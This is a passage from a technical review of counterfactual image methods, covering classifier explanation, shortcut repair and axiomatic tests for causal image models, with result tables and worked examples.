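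They check for adversarial images with the non-adversarial rate, which is the share of successful attempts that also flip a second copy of the classifier, trained from a different random start. Multiplying this rate by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that flipped both networks. Each cell below shows the flip rate first and this share second.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
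| Smile | 99%, 97% | 100%, 91% | 100%, 78% | 81%, 75% |
| Blond hair | 51%, 41% | 92%, 59% | 75%, 39% | 91%, 89% |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34%, 19% | 89%, 11% | 58%, 9% | 94%, 94% |
| Smile with tag, ViT | 59%, 32% | 90%, 14% | 75%, 8% | 67%, 42% |
| Square | 3%, 3% | 32%, 9% | 24%, 9% | 100%, 96% |
| Camelyon17 | 57%, 16% | 93%, 41% | 78%, 47% | 53%, 53% |

SCE has the highest second figure on every task except plain smiles, where it has the lowest. Its flip rate is also the lowest on plain smiles and on Camelyon17, so its gain in reliability sometimes comes with lower effectiveness. The check may also favour SCE, because SCE searches on one distilled copy of the classifier and the check uses another. If both copies were trained similarly, an image made for one will probably work on the other.

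The paper measures sparsity by comparing the changes in a list of nameable attributes:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of the other changes}}{\text{largest change}}.$$

If the smile changes by 0.8 and every other attribute by 0.2, the sparsity score is 0.75. Halving all these changes still gives 0.75, so the score doesn't depend on the size of the edit. SCE and ACE had similar sparsity on four of the six tasks, and SCE was well ahead on both tasks with a tag. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two counterfactuals' attribute changes, so two unrelated changes score 1. SCE had the highest diversity on all six tasks, for example 0.73 on smiles against 0.42 for DiME.

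The comparison does not measure distance from the original, for example with L1 or LPIPS. That omission fits the argument of Bender and colleagues, but it leaves unknown how much similarity SCE gives up for its other advantages.

They also removed SCE's mechanisms one at a time on Square. Background change compares how often the counterfactuals changed the background with how often the classifier relies on it, so 100% is a match. The last column shows how much of a classifier's error the counterfactuals removed in the repair experiment described below.

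| Version | Flip rate | Background change | Diversity | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 55% | 0.75 | 33% |
| No sparsity step | 100% | 26% | 0.07 | 69% |
| No smoothing | 2% | 0% | 0.37 | 0% |
| No lock | 98% | 91% | 0.07 | 90% |
| Full SCE | 100% | 104% | 0.96 | 93% |

Without smoothing, the search rarely succeeded, much like ACE on the same data. The lock affected diversity a lot but repair only a little, probably because Square has only one shortcut to find. A classifier with several shortcuts would test sufficiency better.

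### Repairing a classifier

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the repair works. Suppose blond men are rare in the training data, and the classifier has learned to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. A search that starts from a blond woman may then return a blond man, whom the classifier labels "not blond". A teacher compares the two images, sees that the hair is still blond and keeps the label "blond". The classifier then trains again with this labelled image added to its data, which gives it another example of the rare group it mislabelled.

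This use depends on sparsity. If the search had changed both the hair and the gender, it would have produced an image of a dark-haired man, correctly labelled "not blond". The training data already contains many such images, so adding another would not help separate hair colour from gender.

The 2025 comparison used an automatic teacher with access to the correct answers. The score is the percentage by which the classifier's error rate fell on test data without the shortcut, so an improvement from 80% to 90% accuracy counts as 50%.

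| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 38% | 3% | 8% | 70% |
| Smile with tag, ViT | 16% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Square | 0% | 9% | −3% | 93% |
| Camelyon17 | 7% | −4% | 16% | 22% |

SCE leads by a wide margin on the three tasks with artificial shortcuts, but it leads FastDiME by only 6 points on the tissue slides. Bender and colleagues nonetheless report a wide margin on every dataset. They describe the test as a reproducible simulation of a study with people. The test shows that the images contain useful information, but it gives little evidence about whether people can understand them, because an automatic teacher can judge a change that a person would overlook.

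Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this kind of repair with counterfactuals to four other ways of correcting a classifier when data are scarce and shortcuts are strong. It improved generalisation most consistently. The study isn't fully independent, because Bender also helped develop the method.

### Changes that affect the whole image

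SCE measures understandability in pixels, although its designers define it in terms of nameable features. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* objects that a sparsity penalty on pixels would make it impossible to find a counterfactual image that differs only in lighting. Lighting is a single, simple feature, but changing it alters every pixel.

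A penalty discourages changes, sometimes strongly, but doesn't make them impossible. Suppose either of two edits to the photograph with 150,528 pixel values would flip the classifier. One brightens the image by adding 0.1 to every value, and the other changes the 7,500 values of the mouth by 0.5 each. The L1 distance is about 15,000 for the lighting edit and 3,800 for the mouth edit, so a search with an L1 penalty favors the mouth edit. The L2 distance is 39 for the lighting edit and 43 for the mouth edit, so a search with an L2 penalty favors the lighting edit. The classifier is the same in both cases, so a user who sees only one result could easily mistake an effect of the distance measure for a property of the classifier.

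The paper's method, *Counterfactual Attacks*, moves an image's code without any distance penalty. It stops when the classifier's output reaches a chosen level, such as 0.75, so only the starting point and the early stop keep the result near the original. For some faces the code was a poor fit, and the reconstruction had a different profile, eyes or hair even before the search began. The experiments covered digits and classifiers for age, attractiveness, gender and smiling, but not the lighting case.

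Square is a partial test because its shortcut covers most of the image. ACE rarely changed the classifier's prediction there, while SCE readily changed the background, even with its L1 penalty and inpainting. But the square and the background occupy separate regions, whereas a change of lighting overlaps with everything else. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, led by the first author of the SCE paper, acknowledges that SCE's sparsity and lock work only for features in separate places. After a change of lighting, a lock on the changed pixels would cover the whole image and leave no pixels free to change in a second counterfactual.

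Its replacement, DiDAE, edits the embedding that a pretrained network computes for the image. A dictionary lists directions in the embedding space, each intended to represent one feature, and an edit moves the image along a single direction:

$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the direction for feature $k$ and $\delta_k$ the size of the step. A diffusion model then draws the image for $z'$. Sparsity now means changing one entry in the dictionary, however many pixels that affects. The step goes to the edge of the range that the feature covers in the data, so DiDAE doesn't look for a minimal change at all.

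In one test, DiDAE showed that a classifier distinguishing freight cars from passenger cars used a feature automatically named "tracks". The images showed that this meant a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture. This feature depends on the composition of the whole photograph, so a mask around one region would have hidden it. One round of repair on the feature raised accuracy, averaged over groups with and without it, from 96.4% to 97.2%.

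The approach moves the difficulty to the dictionary. If a direction mixes two features, the edit counts as sparse but changes both.

### Trivial counterfactuals

Even a clear, sparse change can be uninformative. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues call counterfactual images "trivial" if they merely strengthen or remove the attribute being classified. For example, when a smile classifier fails on a smiling face, the explanation might show the same face with a bigger smile. The developer already knew that smiles affect the classifier, and she still doesn't know why it failed on this face. If changing the skin colour corrects the answer, however, she has found a bias she needs to fix.

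Preferring the smallest change makes this problem worse. The most direct way to change the output of a reasonably good smile classifier is usually to change the smile, so the nearest realistic counterfactual will often be trivial.

The DiVE method searches the code of an autoencoder and penalises changes to both the pixels and the code. It estimates how strongly each entry of the code influences the classifier using the Fisher information, which here is the average squared gradient of the classifier's log-probability for a label. It then divides the entries into groups and changes only one group in each counterfactual image. If that group excludes the most influential entries, the image has to change the classifier's answer in some other way. In one example, such images changed the answer while the man in them stayed bald, which revealed a weakness in the classifier.

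Rodríguez and colleagues assume that the most influential entries usually represent the intended attribute. This assumption would fail on Square, where the classifier's strongest cue is the background, which is the shortcut. A developer who dismissed the images from the most influential group as trivial would discard the one she needed to find the shortcut. Bender and colleagues take nearly the opposite position and count it as a failure of fidelity when a method changes a minor feature instead of the dominant one. A lock can serve both aims, because the first image can show the dominant feature and the lock then forces the second to show a different one.

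A trivial counterfactual also has some value. It confirms that the classifier responds to the right feature, which nobody can take for granted.

### How people edit misclassified images

These arguments don't establish what people would change. Delaney and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make counterfactual images by hand. They trained a network on MNIST digits and picked 50 of the 107 test images it got wrong. For each image, 42 computer science students saw the network's label and the correct label, then added or erased pixels with a drawing tool to help the program label the image correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five people edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as bicycles and pizzas.

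Four programs processed the same images: a minimal-edit method based on the work of Wachter and colleagues, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, REVISE, and CEM-PN, which combines a sparsity penalty with an autoencoder.

On the digits, people changed the images significantly more than every program except REVISE, whose edits were larger than people's in L1 and about equal in L2. Telling the students to change as little as possible made their edits smaller, but still larger than the computed minimal edits. Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's drawings of an image before measuring the distance. An average drawing is never farther from the original than the individual drawings are on average, so this can only have understated how much people changed the images.

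People also made more recognisable images than the programs did. When the network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs altered a few pixels almost imperceptibly. The network gave the digits edited by people an average probability of 0.94, against 0.66 for the best program. Human edits were also closer to typical examples of the correct class than those of any program, as measured in the network's internal features. Results on other measures of realism were less clear. REVISE had by far the best score on one that compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the data.

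Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for a small change, but judge its size by meaning instead of pixel differences and keep a typical member of the target class in mind. This supports the preference for one clear change to a feature people can name.

The study shows what people produce, which may differ from what helps them understand a classifier. The students knew the correct label but, as far as the paper describes, couldn't test the network's response while they drew, so they couldn't know when a smaller edit would have been enough. Their safest option was to draw a clear digit. A drawing tool also makes it easy to add a stroke but almost impossible to adjust hundreds of grey values slightly, so the method discouraged the edits that programs tend to make.

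A digit or doodle consists of a few strokes, and adding one often adds a complete, meaningful part. A photograph also has light, texture and colour, which few people could repaint by hand, so the results don't show whether people would regard a change of lighting as small. The students always moved an image towards its correct class, whereas a counterfactual image for a correct prediction has to move towards a wrong one. People might make different edits in that case, for example when turning a real smile into a serious expression.

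### The case for small changes

The main argument for small changes is that a large change doesn't isolate what altered the prediction. Bender and colleagues accept that an arbitrary image from the other side of the decision boundary has this problem. Zeng and colleagues similarly define visual counterfactuals as images that change the prediction while preserving whatever is irrelevant to the decision. The human edits also have this weakness. Adding rotor blades makes a doodle look like a helicopter, but just one of the strokes might have been enough to change the network's prediction.

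*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a brain scan with a tumour that a classifier labels "no tumour". The method looks for roughly the smallest change to the fewest pixels that makes the classifier answer "tumour". A clinician can then see how close the classifier was to the right answer and where the missing evidence lay. If the method had drawn a large, typical tumour instead, she would have learned little about why the classifier missed this one.

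Some evidence from people also favors the smallest change. According to the title of a paper by Kuhl and colleagues (2022), which Delaney and colleagues cite, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones, though in an abstract setting.

Much of this argument supports sparsity more than minimality. If an edit changes five separate features, there are 30 ways to restore some of them but not all, and a developer may have to try many before she knows which changes were necessary. If it changes only the mouth, she knows that changing the mouth is enough to change the label, even if the edit is larger than necessary. To learn how much of a smile the classifier requires, she needs the minimal version, which she can find by gradually reducing the change to the mouth until the original label returns. A faint change spread across the image is a less useful starting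 point, because strengthening it changes the background along with the mouth.

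## Effectiveness and preservation in causal image models

The methods described so far make counterfactual images to explain a classifier. Other methods instead make them to answer causal questions, such as what a brain scan would look like if the patient were 20 years older. For these methods, "effectiveness" means that the requested attribute has changed, as judged by an attribute predictor, a separate network trained to recognise that attribute in an image.

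Suppose a classifier sorts brain scans into "over 65" and "under 65". Most of the older patients in its training data came from one hospital, which prints a caption in the corner of each scan, and the classifier has learned to rely on the caption. For a 55-year-old patient, a good explanation adds the caption and leaves the brain unchanged, because the caption changes the label. This image would fail as a causal image, because ageing doesn't add a caption. A good causal image shows larger ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain that grow with age) and no caption. It is correct even if this classifier still labels it "under 65", in which case it fails as an explanation.

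### Three tests from Pearl's axioms

A structural causal model treats an image as the output of a function, $x = g(a, \varepsilon)$, where $a$ stands for the attributes that directly affect the image, such as age, and $\varepsilon$ for everything else, such as the shape of a patient's skull. Answering a causal question takes three steps. The program works out $\varepsilon$ from the original image (abduction), replaces $a$ with the requested attributes $a'$ (action), and computes $g(a', \varepsilon)$ (prediction). $T(x, a, a')$ denotes the image these three steps produce.

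Nobody can scan the same patient on the same day at two different ages, so there is no correct image to compare the result with. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, instead test for properties that hold in every causal model. They take these from the axioms of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models:

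- Composition: a request that changes nothing should return the original. The error is $d\bigl(x,\, T(x, a, a)\bigr)$, and repeating the request several times shows how errors build up.
- Reversibility: changing an attribute and changing it back should also return the original. The error is $d\bigl(x,\, T(T(x, a, a'), a', a)\bigr)$.
- Effectiveness: the new image should have the requested attributes. For attribute $k$ with predictor $A_k$, the error is $d_k\bigl(A_k(T(x, a, a')),\, a'_k\bigr)$.

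Reversibility applies only if the image and its attributes determine $\varepsilon$ completely. In that case the changed image has the same $\varepsilon$ as the original, so restoring the old attributes restores the old image. Adding sunglasses to a face breaks this condition, because the sunglasses could hide many different pairs of eyes. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the condition holds in most real cases.

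### A model that always returns its input

To see how the tests work together, take an image described by two numbers, a mouth (0 for serious, 1 for smiling) and a background brightness. The original is (0, 100). Model A returns its input whatever the request. Model B always draws the requested mouth but darkens the background by 10% each time it runs. With the L1 distance, the errors are:

| Model | No change requested | Smile added, then removed | Error in the requested smile |
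|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 19 | 0 |

Model B's background falls from 100 to 90 on the first run and to 81 on the second. Model A is useless even though it is perfect on two of the three tests, so averaging the three results, or reporting only the first two, could make it look better than Model B.

Monteiro and colleagues ran this check on handwritten digits in different colours. A model that returned its input had no error on composition or reversibility, but only 10.5% of its images showed the requested digit, about what one would expect if a tenth of the requests asked for the digit already there. The model at the other extreme was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose codes are partly random. With the part that encodes the original removed, it drew the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but its composition error was 19.0 brightness levels per pixel value.

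The complete VAE reached 98.7%, with a composition error of 6.0 after one request to change nothing. After ten such requests, the error had grown to 17.4, almost as large as for the version that never encoded the original. This rapid growth would not have been visible from a single run.

Effectiveness also has to cover attributes that nobody asked to change. In one version of the training data, each digit had its own narrow range of colours. The VAE trained on it still drew the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but the error in colour rose from 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points of the colour scale, because changing the digit also changed the colour to one typical of the new digit. The error fell to 2.3 points when 1% of the training digits had random colours and the researchers resampled the data to give these rare combinations more weight.

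A model can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Suppose a model mirrors the whole face whenever it adds a smile and mirrors it back whenever it removes one. It returns the original image when asked for no change, restores the original after adding and then removing a smile, and produces every requested smile. Since mirrored faces are about as common as unmirrored ones, comparing its output with the training photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake either. The tests can rule out internally inconsistent models, but as Monteiro and colleagues point out, data alone can't identify the true causal model.

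### How much of the original to keep

Monteiro and colleagues used a much deeper VAE, with 42 layers of codes, for photographs of faces. They could copy the codes for all the layers from the original photograph, or copy some and have the model generate the rest. These are the results for smiles. The F1 score combines the share of requested smiles that the predictor detected with the share of detected smiles that had been requested, and a perfect score is 1.

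| Layers copied | Composition error | Reversibility error | F1 for the smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 59.5 | 0.984 |
| 8 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 0.933 |
| 24 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 0.886 |
| 42 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.848 |

Copying more layers preserves the face better but makes the model less responsive to the request. There is reason to be cautious about the top score, because the predictor reached only 0.934 on real photographs. With just one layer copied, the model is probably generating standard smiles that are easier to recognise than real ones.

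A training penalty called β, which limits how much the codes can store about the original, has a similar effect. With β at 1, copying every layer gave a composition error of only 1.8, but the F1 score was 0.536, and the model nearly returned its input unchanged. With β at 10, the composition error was 12.2 and the F1 score was 0.952.

### A score for the right distance

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary VAE, a deeper one with several layers of codes (HVAE) and a GAN. It left out reversibility as a criterion, since some changes can't be undone, and added realism and minimality.

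The causal graphs in these models specify which attributes affect which others, so preservation means keeping fixed only the attributes that the requested change doesn't affect. Turning a bearded man into a woman, for example, should also remove the beard. In the digit images, stroke thickness affects brightness, so making the strokes thicker should also make them brighter, but making them brighter should leave their thickness unchanged.

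For minimality they use counterfactual latent divergence (CLD), which compares images by their codes in a separate VAE. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the original and the counterfactual image. Let $S$ be the distances from the original to real images that share its value of the attribute, and $S'$ the distances to real images with the requested value. Then

$$\text{CLD} = \log\Bigl(w_1\, e^{P(S' \le \delta)} + w_2\, e^{P(S \ge \delta)}\Bigr),$$

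and lower is better. The first probability is high if the counterfactual image is farther from the original than most real images with the requested value, which means it changed too much. The second is high if the image is closer than most real images with the old value, which means it changed too little. The weights depend on how much the attribute alters an image.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, the images with the old value lie at distances from 1 to 4, and those with the requested value lie at distances from 6 to 10. A counterfactual image at distance 5 scores 0, the best possible score. An unchanged copy of the original scores 0.62, as does an image at distance 11. Unlike composition and reversibility, the score therefore penalises a model that always returns its input. But it doesn't measure minimality in the strict sense, because a smaller change can get a worse score. It also doesn't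 depend on what changed, so an image at distance 5 whose only change is an irrelevant new background would also score 0. The triangulation loss in Mirror-CFE has the same limitation.

When the attribute has little effect on the distances, $S$ and $S'$ are nearly the same and no image can keep both probabilities low. With equal weights, the best possible score is then about 0.5.

The benchmark's results on digits show why CLD can't stand alone:

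| Model | Requested digit appears | Composition error (L1) | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 97.2% | 0.44 | 0.272 |
| VAE | 77.5% | 2.60 | 0.268 |
| GAN | 45.1% | 3.81 | 0.286 |

The HVAE is clearly the best model on the first two measures, but the VAE has a slightly better CLD. The HVAE's lead shows that a better model can improve effectiveness and preservation at the same time.

On faces, the requested attributes initially had no effect on the HVAE's images. Melistas and colleagues had to train it further, using classifiers to penalise it when a requested attribute didn't appear. They then measured effectiveness with different classifiers so that the HVAE had no unfair advantage.

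The choice of distance also affected the composition results on faces. On the simpler of two causal graphs, the VAE's L1 error fell from 127.8 after one request for no change to 123.4 after ten, an apparent improvement. But LPIPS worsened over the same runs, rising from 0.295 to 0.424. This is consistent with the images, in which the VAE gradually blurred and distorted the face.

### Turning up the guidance

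Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, study the same trade-off in diffusion models. Their program runs the denoising process backwards to turn the original into noise, which serves as $\varepsilon$, and then denoises it again with the new attributes. The result often changes too little, so the second run uses guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove twice, once with the attributes ($n_a$) and once without them ($n_0$), and the program removes

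$$n = n_0 + \omega\,(n_a - n_0).$$

The weight $\omega$ is the guidance strength. At 1, the program uses the prediction with attributes unchanged, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the attributes make. If one entry of the prediction is 2 without attributes and 3 with them, a strength of 3 gives 5.

The difference $n_a - n_0$ reflects all the attributes, including those that should not change. Adding a smile to a young man's face therefore also exaggerates his youth and masculinity. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

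Their remedy splits the attributes into groups and gives each group its own strength:

$$n = n_0 + \sum_{m} \omega_m\,\bigl(n_{(m)} - n_0\bigr),$$

where $n_{(m)}$ is the prediction when the model receives only the attributes in group $m$. Usually there are two groups. One contains the requested attribute and anything it causes, and the other contains the rest. If the smile adds 1 to that entry and age adds 0.5, a strength of 3 for both adds 4.5 in total, 1.5 of it from age. Lowering the strength for age to 1.2 reduces its contribution to 0.6. No retraining is needed when the strengths change, but two groups require three predictions per step instead of two.

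The table gives results for requests to change the smile on 1,000 test faces. AUC measures how well a predictor separates faces that should have an attribute from faces that shouldn't, with 100 for perfect separation and 50 for guessing. The last column is the average pixel error after reversing the change.

| Guidance strength | Smile AUC | Male AUC | Young AUC | Reversal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
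| 1.0 for all | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| 1.5 for all | 95.5 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 0.163 |
| 2.0 for all | 97.7 | 99.6 | 88.3 | 0.203 |
| 3.0 for all | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| 2.0 for smile, 1.2 for the rest | 97.0 | 97.3 | 79.7 | 0.146 |
| 3.0 for smile, 1.2 for the rest | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |

When all attributes share one strength, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 gains 9 points on the smile and adds 0.050 to the reversal error. Raising it from 2.0 to 3.0 gains only 1.1 points and adds 0.060. Age also becomes easier to recognise, although it was not meant to change. The predictor's AUC for "young" is 82.8 on real photographs and 90.3 on generated faces, so the generated faces probably look younger or older than real ones.

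Splitting the guidance improves the trade-off considerably. With a strength of 2.0 for the smile, it lowers the smile score by 0.7 points but cuts the reversal error by 28%, and the AUC for "young" rises by 1.1 points instead of 9.7.

The same problem occurred in mammograms. When Xia and colleagues asked the model to change breast density with strong guidance for all attributes, extra circular skin markers appeared in the image. Split guidance left the markers as they were.

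The gains are less consistent than this suggests. For requests to change age, applying a guidance strength of 3.0 to all attributes raised the AUC for "male" by 4.2 points, while splitting the guidance lowered it by 5.7. Xia and colleagues treat a lower AUC for an unrequested attribute as better, but a fall means sex has become harder to recognise, which is also an unwanted change. They also write that splitting gives better reversals at matched strengths, but at the lowest strength, 1.2, LPIPS after reversal was slightly worse with split guidance for all three face attributes. One possible reason is that in training the model received either all the attributes or none, never a single group.

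They don't report composition, because a request for no change leaves it unclear which attributes belong in which group. They could avoid this problem by requesting a smile for a face that is already smiling and keeping the guidance strength for the smile at 3.0. Any change in the face would then come from the guidance and the redrawing.

### What explanation research can use

Methods for explaining classifiers could use the composition test. Many of them redraw the image with a generative model, and the usual similarity scores combine the redrawing errors with the change that flips the class. To measure the redrawing errors separately, a developer could run the same method with the original class as the target. If the result is 0.08 from the original and the counterfactual image is 0.10 away, most of that distance probably has nothing to do with the classifier. She would have to make sure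 the generator runs, because a search that stops as soon as the label is right would return the original image unchanged, leaving the generator's errors unmeasured.

Reversibility doesn't extend to searches for the smallest change. In the linear example, the search moves the original image by 2 units, to just past the decision boundary. A second search, for the old label, stops as soon as it crosses back over the boundary. The result is still about 2 units from the original, although both searches worked as intended. Mirror-CFE's full reflection would be reversible, at least in feature space, because reflecting a point twice returns it to its starting position.

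Effectiveness has to be judged differently for causal image models and visual explanations. If faint noise makes an attribute predictor label a face as smiling, the causal image is wrong, because the person isn't smiling. But if the same noise changes the prediction of a classifier being explained, the image correctly shows a weakness of that classifier.

Researchers studying explanations can measure changes in other attributes, as Bender and colleagues do for sparsity, but they can't treat all of these changes as errors. When a causal model darkens a person's hair, the person's sex should stay the same, but an explanation of the hair classifier that used a male face as evidence against blond hair should be allowed to change it. Guidance that holds sex fixed would improve the causal image but hide the classifier's shortcut from the developer.
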